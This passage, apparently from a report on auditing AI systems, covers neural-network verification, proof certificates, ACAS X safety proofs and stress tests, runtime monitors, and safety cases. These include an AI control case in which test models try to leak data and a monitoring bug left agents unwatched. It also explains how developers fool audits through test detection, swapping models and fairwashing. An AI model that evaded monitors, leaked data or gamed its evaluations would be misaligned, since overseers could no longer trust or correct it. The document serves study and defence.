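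An honest developer's network is unlikely to contain such a trick, and ordinary rounding matters only when an output lies very close to the threshold. An auditor can allow for ordinary rounding by requiring a margin, for example that y stays above 0.01 instead of 0. A margin doesn't help against a developer who designs the network to amplify rounding errors.

Ladner and colleagues also recorded many ordinary bugs. The judges marked 1,135 answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The tool Agate gave 955 of them, which its author blames on a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Seven other tools gave the remaining 180, including one from alpha-beta-CROWN. Five tools had no recorded errors.

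Two benchmarks exist only to catch such errors. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that standard searches rarely find, so it is more likely to catch a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. On the main track, the judges recorded errors for alpha-beta-CROWN and two other tools only on these two benchmarks.

Elsewhere, the judges could detect a false proof only if some other tool found a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims about the small transformers, in about a second each, and received full marks, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. But the benchmark's makers had filtered out most claims with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT has a built-in check for unsound bounds, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other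 benchmarks. The scores can't establish whether ACT has a much better method for transformers or some of its 200 proofs are false.

Some "proved" answers are not meant as proofs. SobolBox, which reported 204 such answers, searches for the most extreme outputs it can find and reports that a claim holds if none of those outputs violates it. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". An auditor should therefore ask what method produced a verifier's verdict.

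The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. In earlier years, an input could count even if it lay slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. From 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the judges run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the judges don't count another tool's proof of the claim as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that a borderline counterexample might pass on one machine and fail on another.

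### Proof certificates

If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone with the network can run it on that input and confirm that the claim is false. An outsider often has no such evidence for a reported proof, only the verdict. A proof certificate provides evidence by recording the steps of the proof so that a separate and much simpler program can check them.

A certificate for the worked example would list the two cases and, for each one, how to combine known facts to reach the conclusion:

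| Case | Formula for y | Facts to combine | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2 | 2x2 + 0.5 | 2 times (x2 ≥ 0) | y ≥ 0.5 |
| x1 < x2 | x1 + x2 + 0.5 | 1 times (x1 ≥ 0), plus 1 times (x2 ≥ 0) | y ≥ 0.5 |

The checker confirms, without any searching, that the two cases cover every input, that each formula matches the network, and that the arithmetic is right. The same method works for larger ReLU networks. Once the splits have fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, each case consists only of linear inequalities. If no input in a case violates the claim, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some list of multipliers combines those inequalities into a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 0.5.

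Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added certificates of this kind to the Marabou verifier in 2022. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, they report that Marabou produced them for almost all the ACAS Xu claims they tried, with little extra running time. Other researchers have since rewritten the checker in a language that uses exact arithmetic and proved the checker correct. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a common format so that one checker can handle proofs from different verifiers.

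Certificates make a proof auditable because the auditor no longer has to trust the program that found it. The insurer could search for a proof for weeks on its own computers, using any verifier, and hand over the result. This matters more as AI writes more of the software. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 claims with no recorded errors. Its two makers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and describe it as "vibe-coded". With a certificate, an auditor could accept one of its proofs without reading its code.

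The competition doesn't require certificates yet, though Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal. A certificate for each of ACT's 200 proofs would have settled whether those proofs were valid.

Some problems remain even with a perfect checker. A proof with millions of splits has an enormous certificate. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't rule out the rounding tricks that Szász and colleagues demonstrated. The auditor also has to confirm that the network in the certificate is the one in use, and normally needs its weights to check the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the weights secret, but they usually prove a different kind of statement, such as that a particular model produced a particular output.

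### Compact proofs

Branch and bound analyzes a network's arithmetic without using any understanding of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues asked whether that understanding could shorten a proof.

One experiment used small transformers trained to read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the number of runs by 64.

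A proof that uses knowledge of how the network works can take fewer steps. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that receives the most. For each possible largest number, a proof can therefore calculate how much attention the smaller numbers could draw away in the worst case and whether that could change the answer. Each calculation covers a large group of inputs. If the worst case in a group might produce a mistake, the proof has to count every input in the group as a possible mistake, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the network's actual accuracy.

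Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs, which differ in how much of the mechanism they use, and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Proofs can therefore also be used to test an explanation, because a proof will guarantee very little if the explanation it is based on is wrong or leaves out something important.

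The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small irregularities in the weights that no explanation accounts for. These mostly cancel out when the network runs. A short proof can't check each one, so it has to assume that they all add to the error, and this assumed error grows from step to step.

This kind of proof suits the insurer's accuracy claim better than a robustness proof, because it puts an upper bound on how often the network is wrong and doesn't require it to be right every time. But Gross and colleagues could list every possible input and count each one equally. Nobody can list every possible hospital bill, and some kinds of bill are far more common than others.

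Later work has extended the approach to other small networks. Yip and colleagues studied networks that do clock arithmetic, explaining a type of layer that the original proofs did not cover and setting limits on its behavior. Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross studied networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Proofs based only on earlier researchers' explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee.

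All these networks perform tasks that a programmer could code in a line or two, so the researchers knew what procedure to look for. To prove something similar about the insurer's model, someone would first have to work out how it evaluates a hospital bill.

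## Combining proofs, tests and written safety arguments

Verifiers can't yet prove much about a model as large as the insurer's, and testers can always miss a failure. An auditor who combines proofs and tests can often conclude more than either would support alone.

### Bracketing

Suppose the insurer's fraud filter is a network small enough for a verifier. An auditor takes 100 forged bills that the filter catches and asks how many it would still catch if a forger slightly changed the amounts. Testers find changes that get 35 of the bills past the filter. For 50 others, the verifier proves that no permitted change would work. This brackets the share of bills on which the filter is robust:

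50/100 ≤ robust share ≤ 1 − 35/100

The true figure is between 50% and 65%, and 15 bills remain undecided. An auditor who had only the attack results might have reported 65%. Better attacks would lower the upper limit and better proofs would raise the lower one. Comparing the two sets of results can also expose errors, because if the testers broke a bill that the verifier had proved safe, one of the results would have to be wrong.

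The bracket describes only these 100 bills. If the auditor picked them at random from a much larger collection, the Clopper–Pearson method gives 95% confidence limits of roughly 40% and 74% for the whole collection.

### Testing a proof's assumptions

Another way to divide the work is to prove that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions and then have testers look for cases where the assumptions fail. Researchers did both for one version of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how fast to climb or descend. It is the successor to TCAS, whose advice conflicted with air traffic control's before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

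The specification for ACAS X forbids near-collisions, in which another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS X picks its advice from a table of scores with tens of millions of entries, too many to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead worked out "safe regions" in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). These are the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice prevents a near-collision if the pilot follows it.

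For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, head-on, and closing at 1,000 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It takes about 2.4 seconds more to gain the remaining 61 of the 100 feet needed. The advice is therefore safe if the other aircraft is at least 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet, or roughly 6,100 feet away. The full model also covers pilots who take up to five seconds to react and may steer the wrong way in the meantime.

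*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the safety theorem in this form, slightly simplified here:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acceleration; motion)*] no near-collision

"init" covers some basic conditions, and L means that the aircraft are in the safe region for the current advice. The system either issues new advice that passes the test ?L or keeps the old advice. The pilot then accelerates and the aircraft move. The star means that this cycle can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the conclusion holds for every sequence of these events. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, even with software to check it.

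Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the advice in the table. They found parts of the table that were provably safe and others where following the advice could lead to a near-collision, and reported these to the developers. Some of the mismatches might have been harmless, because the comparison rejected any advice that wasn't safe forever, even if ACAS X would have corrected it in time. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the safe regions to allow for later corrections and still found cases that conflicted with the theorem.

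The proof assumes perfect sensors, a pilot who complies, and two aircraft that don't turn. It also assumes that the other aircraft, called the intruder, keeps a constant rate of climb. It leaves out the special advice for encounters with several intruders and the messages that two equipped aircraft exchange to coordinate their manoeuvres.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested the same version, run 13, in a simulator. A learning algorithm controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following advice. It earned a reward for causing a near-collision, and a larger reward if the flying was realistic. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The encounters began with aircraft already on dangerous courses, and the algorithm searched for the worst that could follow, so these figures aren't failure rates.

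Many of the near-collisions involved behaviour that the proof had assumed would not happen, such as aircraft turning towards each other or suddenly climbing into another's path. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages. ACAS X then told all three pilots to hold the same climb rate, so the aircraft converged without separating in height. The developers already knew about this rare fault, which TCAS shares, and were working on it.

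The search also had gaps. When it found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the algorithm had missed one. Their simulator left out sensor noise, so neither the proof nor the search would have revealed a failure caused by it.

Neither method measures how often ACAS X fails in ordinary flying. For that, Lee and colleagues cite simulations of about 75 million encounters, in which the chance of a near-collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS. They also compared TCAS with a later version of ACAS X by searching for flight paths on which only one of the two had a near-collision. They found 28 for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. An aviation standards body accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

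Researchers can also respond to an attack on an assumption by proving a theorem without it. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too. They proved that, under stated conditions, the pilot always has a way to avoid a collision if the intruder's acceleration stays within a limit. This theorem does not establish whether the ACAS X table recommends that way out.

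### The neural version, ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its table takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that researchers proposed replacing the table with neural networks that need about three megabytes. By 2026, verifiers had settled all 186 standard claims about these networks.

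Those claims concern single outputs, such as the network ordering a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety guarantee must also account for how the aircraft move. A sequence of advice might lead to a collision even if each piece looks reasonable.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked whole encounters by working backwards from every state in which the aircraft are too close. They calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advice that led to the danger. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite,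 they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before the network received them.

The method found collisions within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original network, without rounding. The aircraft still collided, even though they had assumed perfect sensors, instant response to commands and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

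Random simulation finds some of these collisions but misses the more extreme ones. With both aircraft at the same height, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million random encounters. In 150 million such encounters, the system's own aircraft was never flying faster than 452 feet per second when it collided, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved the version with rounding safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whereas the original network allowed a collision at 964. Because these results concern different systems, they can't be combined to place the highest speed at which a collision can happen between 964 and 1,000. An operator who wanted the protection of the proof would have to build the rounding into the aircraft, as Bak and Tran suggest. Even then, the proof covers the aircraft's positions only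 at one-second intervals. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof doesn't rule out a near-collision between those moments.

Proofs about the network can form part of a proof about the whole system. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proved facts about the advice an ACAS Xu network gives in 177 regions of its input space. A separate proof about the aircraft could then use these facts as assumptions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead starts with a set of actions already proved safe for unlimited time, so a network verifier only has to show that the network's actions always belong to that set.

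### Runtime assurance

If nobody can prove that a learned component is safe, engineers can put a simple, verified component around it, an approach called runtime assurance. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a main controller, a monitor that checks it during operation, and a backup controller that takes over when necessary. The proof covers how the three behave together, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

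In the ACAS X theorem, the test ?L can serve as the monitor, and the previous advice, which is still safe, can serve as the backup. The theorem holds whether the new advice comes from a table, a network or a random choice, as long as it has to pass the test.

The protection still depends on the theorem's assumptions, including the assumption that sensors are perfect. A cautious monitor also rejects some advice that would have been fine, and pilots who get too many needless warnings may ignore the ones that matter. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that self-driving cars should also monitor whether the assumptions behind their safety proofs still hold, and switch to a backup if they don't.

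The insurer could write a short program that releases no payment above €5,000 without an employee's signature. A proof could show that the program follows this rule whatever the model decides. Fraudsters could still send bills for €4,900, and busy employees might sign whatever the model recommends. An auditor would also have to check that no payment can bypass the program.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into supporting claims, explains why the main claim follows from them, and gives the evidence for each. It should also list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. This structure makes a safety case a good place to combine proofs, test results and documents that would otherwise be in separate reports.

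Suppose the insurer wants to show that it will wrongly deny fewer than 1% of valid requests between January and March. A short safety case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly denies fewer than 1% of the valid requests it receives | Four wrongful denials in a random sample of 1,000, for an upper limit of 0.91% | The adjusters saw the model's verdicts before giving their own | Have other adjusters judge the files without seeing the verdicts |
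| Every valid request reaches the model | The insurer's written procedure | Clerks reject handwritten requests themselves | Compare post-room records with the model's logs |
| The tested model will decide all requests until the end of March | A daily record of the model version in use | Staff change the approval threshold, or a cheaper model decides dental requests | Record the settings too, and trace some requests of each type |

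If all three supporting claims are true, the main claim follows, subject to the statistical limit's 5% error rate. Suppose the post-room records show that clerks wrongly reject 0.5% of valid requests. If the model wrongly denied 0.91% of the rest, the total would be about 1.4%, and the evidence would no longer support the main claim. The insurer could fix the post room or limit the claim to requests that reach the model. The limited claim would be true, but it would not cover handwritten requests that clerks wrongly reject.

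Reviewers also have to decide how confident to be in the whole argument. If they are 95% confident in each of three supporting claims, and don't know whether the doubts are related, their confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, tried to put numbers on an argument that a frontier model isn't capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. They found this hard, although trying can improve the argument. They also proposed having language models make the estimates through a structured process that others can repeat. This would make the estimates more consistent, but copies of one model may all overlook the same reason the argument could be wrong.

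*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI agent working inside a company won't leak sensitive data. Testers build models that deliberately try to leak data and see whether the company's safeguards stop them. The argument depends on claims that could each be false, including that the testers brought out the model's full abilities and that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in testing. METR's exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which undermines a claim of the second kind.

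A reviewer can also accept a conclusion while disputing part of the argument for it, as METR did when it questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's early warning threshold. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would have hidden that disagreement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want the most dangerous AI systems to carry a quantitative safety guarantee. They call this approach guaranteed safe AI, and they propose it because they think tests can't justify enough confidence. Testers can miss a failure that a more skilled attacker would find, and a developer can plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per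 decade. This history supports developing a better theory of AI, but engineers made bridges safer without proving that they can't fall.

Dalrymple and colleagues' second premise is that a guarantee needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. Without one, a proof can cover only the outputs, but harm depends on their effects. For ACAS X, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the assumptions about pilots. They think a simulator is too weak if nobody can inspect it. They prefer models that human experts have fully audited or, better still, that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics.

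The guarantee also needs a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. Under this proposal, society would ideally decide how much risk to allow. Finally, the guarantee needs a verifier that produces a proof or a reliable upper limit on the chance of breaking the specification. With a world model, a specification and a verifier, the guarantee holds as long as the world model is right. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier can check what the system does.

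The first objection is that harm is hard to specify. The ACAS X specification fits in a sentence, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice from a chatbot. Any measurable substitute for harm is subject to Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful properties are much easier to state, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too. The examples are convincing, but they don't cover general-purpose chatbots. The second reply is weaker, because a slightly wrong training objective can still produce a useful system, whereas a proof of the wrong property can make people trust a dangerous one.

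Another objection is that world models will be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and want the guarantee to account for the uncertainty. If the chance of an error in the world model is at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is 0.001, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Where people are too complicated to predict, the world model can allow for everything they might do within stated limits, as Cleaveland and colleagues did with the intruder.

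Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route to harm. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be stored in its weights in a form nobody can audit.

The third objection is that proofs don't scale. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, reply that AI can write the proofs and people can check them without trusting the AI. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it's complete. They expect that the systems carrying such proofs generally won't be neural networks. AI would find a useful algorithm, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets the specification. This avoids verifying a huge network,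 but nobody has converted a frontier language model into ordinary code.

The objection about scale is weakening the fastest of the three. The 2022 method with active corners automatically generates the kind of safe-region formula that Jeannin and colleagues had derived by hand, and AI systems have since become far better at mathematics. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the other two problems. Ammann expects that people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions as proofs become more common.

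### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing some of these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original aims were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its safety.

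The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme dropped plans to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Frontier models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together. The programme then cancelled its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Dalrymple had named a formally verified firewall for power grids and other critical infrastructure as a likely first demonstration.

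Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient. There is some precedent for this focus in an earlier American military research programme, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

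ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a funding call that was open until 1 July 2026. It invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to carry out adversarial evaluation.

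## How a developer can pass an audit without complying

A proof, a test result or a safety case covers only the system the auditor saw. Suppose the insurer's model denies older policyholders too often, and the insurer would rather hide this than fix it. It could recognise the auditor's files and give them special answers, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and lowered their emissions during them. It could pass with a fair model and install a different one a week later. Or it could keep the same model but tune it to do better on the test than in ordinary use. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company makes an unfair system look fair.

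### Special answers for outsiders

In September 2021, Facebook told academic researchers that it had given them faulty data. The data came through a programme called Social Science One and should have covered every American user. According to an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, the data left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, about half of Facebook's American users. Wyrich reported in the Daily Dot that Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto of Urbino University, who noticed that the researchers' data didn't match a report Facebook had published.

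*Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's doctoral thesis on auditing deceptive companies, gives a similar example from TikTok. Researchers found that TikTok's research interface left out some videos available on its website and greatly understated how much users had engaged with videos. Godinot makes no claim about intent in such cases, and counts an audit as manipulated if the auditor and the users would get different answers to even one input. An honest bug can meet this definition, but the definition is practical for auditors because comparing answers is far easier than proving a motive.

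### Testing one model and releasing another

The Llama 4 models that Meta released to the public in April 2025 differed from the version it had entered on Chatbot Arena, a well-known leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. Birchtree, a technology blog, quotes LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was customised to please voters. The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged this, and that the ordinary version scored much worse.

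Particle News' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the difficulty of reproducing Llama 4's results to differences between cloud services. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by The Decoder that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

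A company can also change its system while a study is under way. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites criticism that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study of its effect on political polarisation. Whatever the reason for such a change, it makes the findings hard to apply to the platform's usual behaviour.

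### Tuning to the test

Tuning can include real improvements made only where the tester is likely to look. Japanese regulators were using Meta's public, searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms to judge how well the company dealt with scams. A Reuters investigation drawing on internal documents, carried by Carrier Management (2025), reported that Meta staff responded by working out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for to find fraudulent advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found.

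The scams disappeared from Meta's platforms as well as from the library, so users benefited. But regulators who relied on those searches would have overestimated the improvement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Japan did not impose the advertiser checks it had been considering, and that Meta then added the method to a "global playbook" for other countries. Meta denies that it removed the advertisements to mislead anyone, and Identity Week quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone as saying that "to suggest otherwise is disingenuous".

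A developer can also enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had ten between January and March 2025. LMArena publishes scores only for publicly available models, so a company can keep the other scores unpublished by not releasing those versions.

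Picking the best-scoring version raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with models from four other companies or laboratories ranked in between. LMArena, the operator, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is just noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest of several scores benefits from the noise. With a margin of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true level.

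The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing many versions, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 for twenty. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new visitors vote. It also says that any developer may test several versions. Many of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

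New votes remove the benefit of luck but not the advantage of a version that happens to suit the voters. LMArena considers suiting the voters a real improvement and thinks a good benchmark should help companies find it. That depends on whether the voters' preferences match what the model's users need. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on more data from the leaderboard raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but did little for other tasks. LMArena points out that the related test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

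The insurer could pass the statistical test of its accuracy claim by testing many models and choosing the one with the best result. Four wrongful denials in 1,000 valid files are few enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% would do that well only about 3% of the time. But if the insurer tests 27 such models on separate samples, the chance that at least one does so is 54%. An auditor therefore needs to either find out how many versions the insurer tried or retest the chosen one on new files.

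Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena has promised a milder measure. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

### Manipulation-proof auditing

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked what an auditor can guarantee if the company can change its model after the audit. In their setting, the company first declares a model class, meaning the kind of model it uses, such as all linear formulas over certain entries in a file. The auditor sends inputs and records the answers. After the audit, the company may switch to any model in the declared class that gives the same answers to those inputs. The auditor can enforce this by sending the same inputs again.

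Audits usually measure demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates across all requests. An auditor can measure this difference without knowing which requests are valid. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call it the easiest measure of fairness to manipulate, because a company only has to approve more people in one group, whether or not their requests are valid.

A manipulation-proof audit has to meet two requirements. In the form given by Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, they are:

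Fidelity: |gap measured in the audit − true gap of the audited model| < ε

Bounded change: |gap(h′) − gap(h″)| < ε for any two models h′ and h″ in the declared class that agree with every recorded answer

An ordinary random sample can give an accurate estimate without limiting later changes. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 of 2,000 older policyholders' files at random. That sample is large enough to estimate the group's approval rate. But if the insurer's model can produce any combination of answers, the insurer can later change its decisions on the other 1,000 files without changing its answers on the audited ones. It can then set the group's approval rate anywhere within a range of 50 percentage points.

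The declared class can prevent this if it is simple enough. Suppose the insurer declares that its model approves every request up to some amount and denies every larger one. The auditor sorts 1,000 files by amount and asks about the middle one. If the model approves it, the cut-off must be higher, so the auditor next asks about the middle of the upper half. Ten such questions are enough to find the cut-off, which determines the model's decision on all 1,000 files. Any model in the class that gives the same ten answers must also decide every file the same way.

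Yan and Zhang point out that something similar works for linear models under favourable conditions. To make an estimate ten times as precise, a random sample must be about 100 times as large, whereas an auditor who chooses each question based on earlier answers needs only a fixed number of extra questions. They also describe a strategy with the best worst-case performance of any deterministic strategy, but calculating its next question is practically impossible for large classes of models, so they offer an approximation.

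### Why well-chosen queries stop helping

The cut-off example works because each answer reveals something about many other files. Godinot and colleagues proved what happens when the class contains a model for every possible set of answers. The answer to one file then reveals nothing about any other, and the company can change every answer the auditor hasn't recorded. The range of gaps still open to the company is:

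Range = (unaudited share of group 1) + (unaudited share of group 2)

The gap can run from −100 to +100 percentage points, so the range is at most 200 points wide. If the auditor checks 10% of each group, the range is still 180 points wide. To narrow it to 10 points, the auditor would have to check 95% of each group.

The formula depends only on how many files the auditor checks in each group, so it doesn't matter which ones they are. A random sample with the same number from each group does as well as the best strategy, which is why Godinot and colleagues named the theorem "No need to aim". Nothing an auditor can do by sending queries, including random sampling, prevents later changes in this situation.

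A small example shows how much a company could gain. Take 100 claims for payment, 50 from younger policyholders and 50 from older ones. The model approves 30 of the first 50 and 20 of the others, so the gap is 20 points. The insurer could widen it by approving the 20 younger people it had denied or denying the 20 older people it had approved, which makes 40 useful changes. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, give a formula for the increase that an auditor with a limited budget can't prevent:

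Increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s

Here N is the number of useful changes, B is the number of files the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group. If all 20 files the auditor checks are among the 40 that matter, the insurer can still add (40 − 20)/50, or 40 points, for a gap of 60. An auditor who also wants the sample to reflect the true gap may prevent even less, because some of the 20 files must then be ones the insurer had no reason to change.

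These are worst cases, since they assume a company that can build any model and wants the largest possible gap. In experiments with ordinary classifiers, Verma and colleagues found smaller changes than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them.

The limit matters for large models because they can fit almost any set of answers. Godinot and colleagues extend their argument to models that can memorise the audited answers and decide almost everything else by group membership. A model can do this even if it can't produce every possible set of answers. Many modern models can memorise their training data and still work well on new inputs.

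They also tested about 500 configurations of four common model types on three datasets, auditing 10% of each dataset. On the larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for later change. More flexible models left more, and on two of the datasets the most flexible ones came close to the maximum. Godinot's thesis adds that choosing a configuration that is hard to audit would, in most cases, lower the accuracy of a company's model by less than 1%.

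The experiments used tables of data and yes-or-no decisions, which fits the insurer's model but not a chatbot. Even so, an auditor who can only send queries to a large model can measure the gap on the day of the audit, but can't certify what the company will do next. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators therefore need more than black-box access.

### When the developer knows what the auditor expects

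An auditor who knows the business can also check whether a model's answers are believable. If the insurer's model suddenly makes twice as many mistakes as any comparable model, someone may have altered its answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe the auditor's expectations as the set of models the auditor would accept as honest. They assume this set always includes the developer's real model, so no honest developer fails this check. They also assume it includes at least one fair model, because otherwise the auditor could call every developer unfair without sending a query.

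A developer who knows the auditor's expectations can therefore always meet them. At least one model is both believable and fair, so the developer answers the audit as that model would. This rules out the common practice of judging believability with a public dataset, because a developer can work out answers that pass.

The 100 claims show the difference secrecy makes. Suppose the auditor has the correct decision for each claim, and the model gets 10 wrong, including five wrongful denials of older policyholders. The insurer can close the 20-point gap by changing ten denials in the older group to approvals, which gives both groups 30 approvals. The auditor will treat more than 15 errors as a sign of manipulation.

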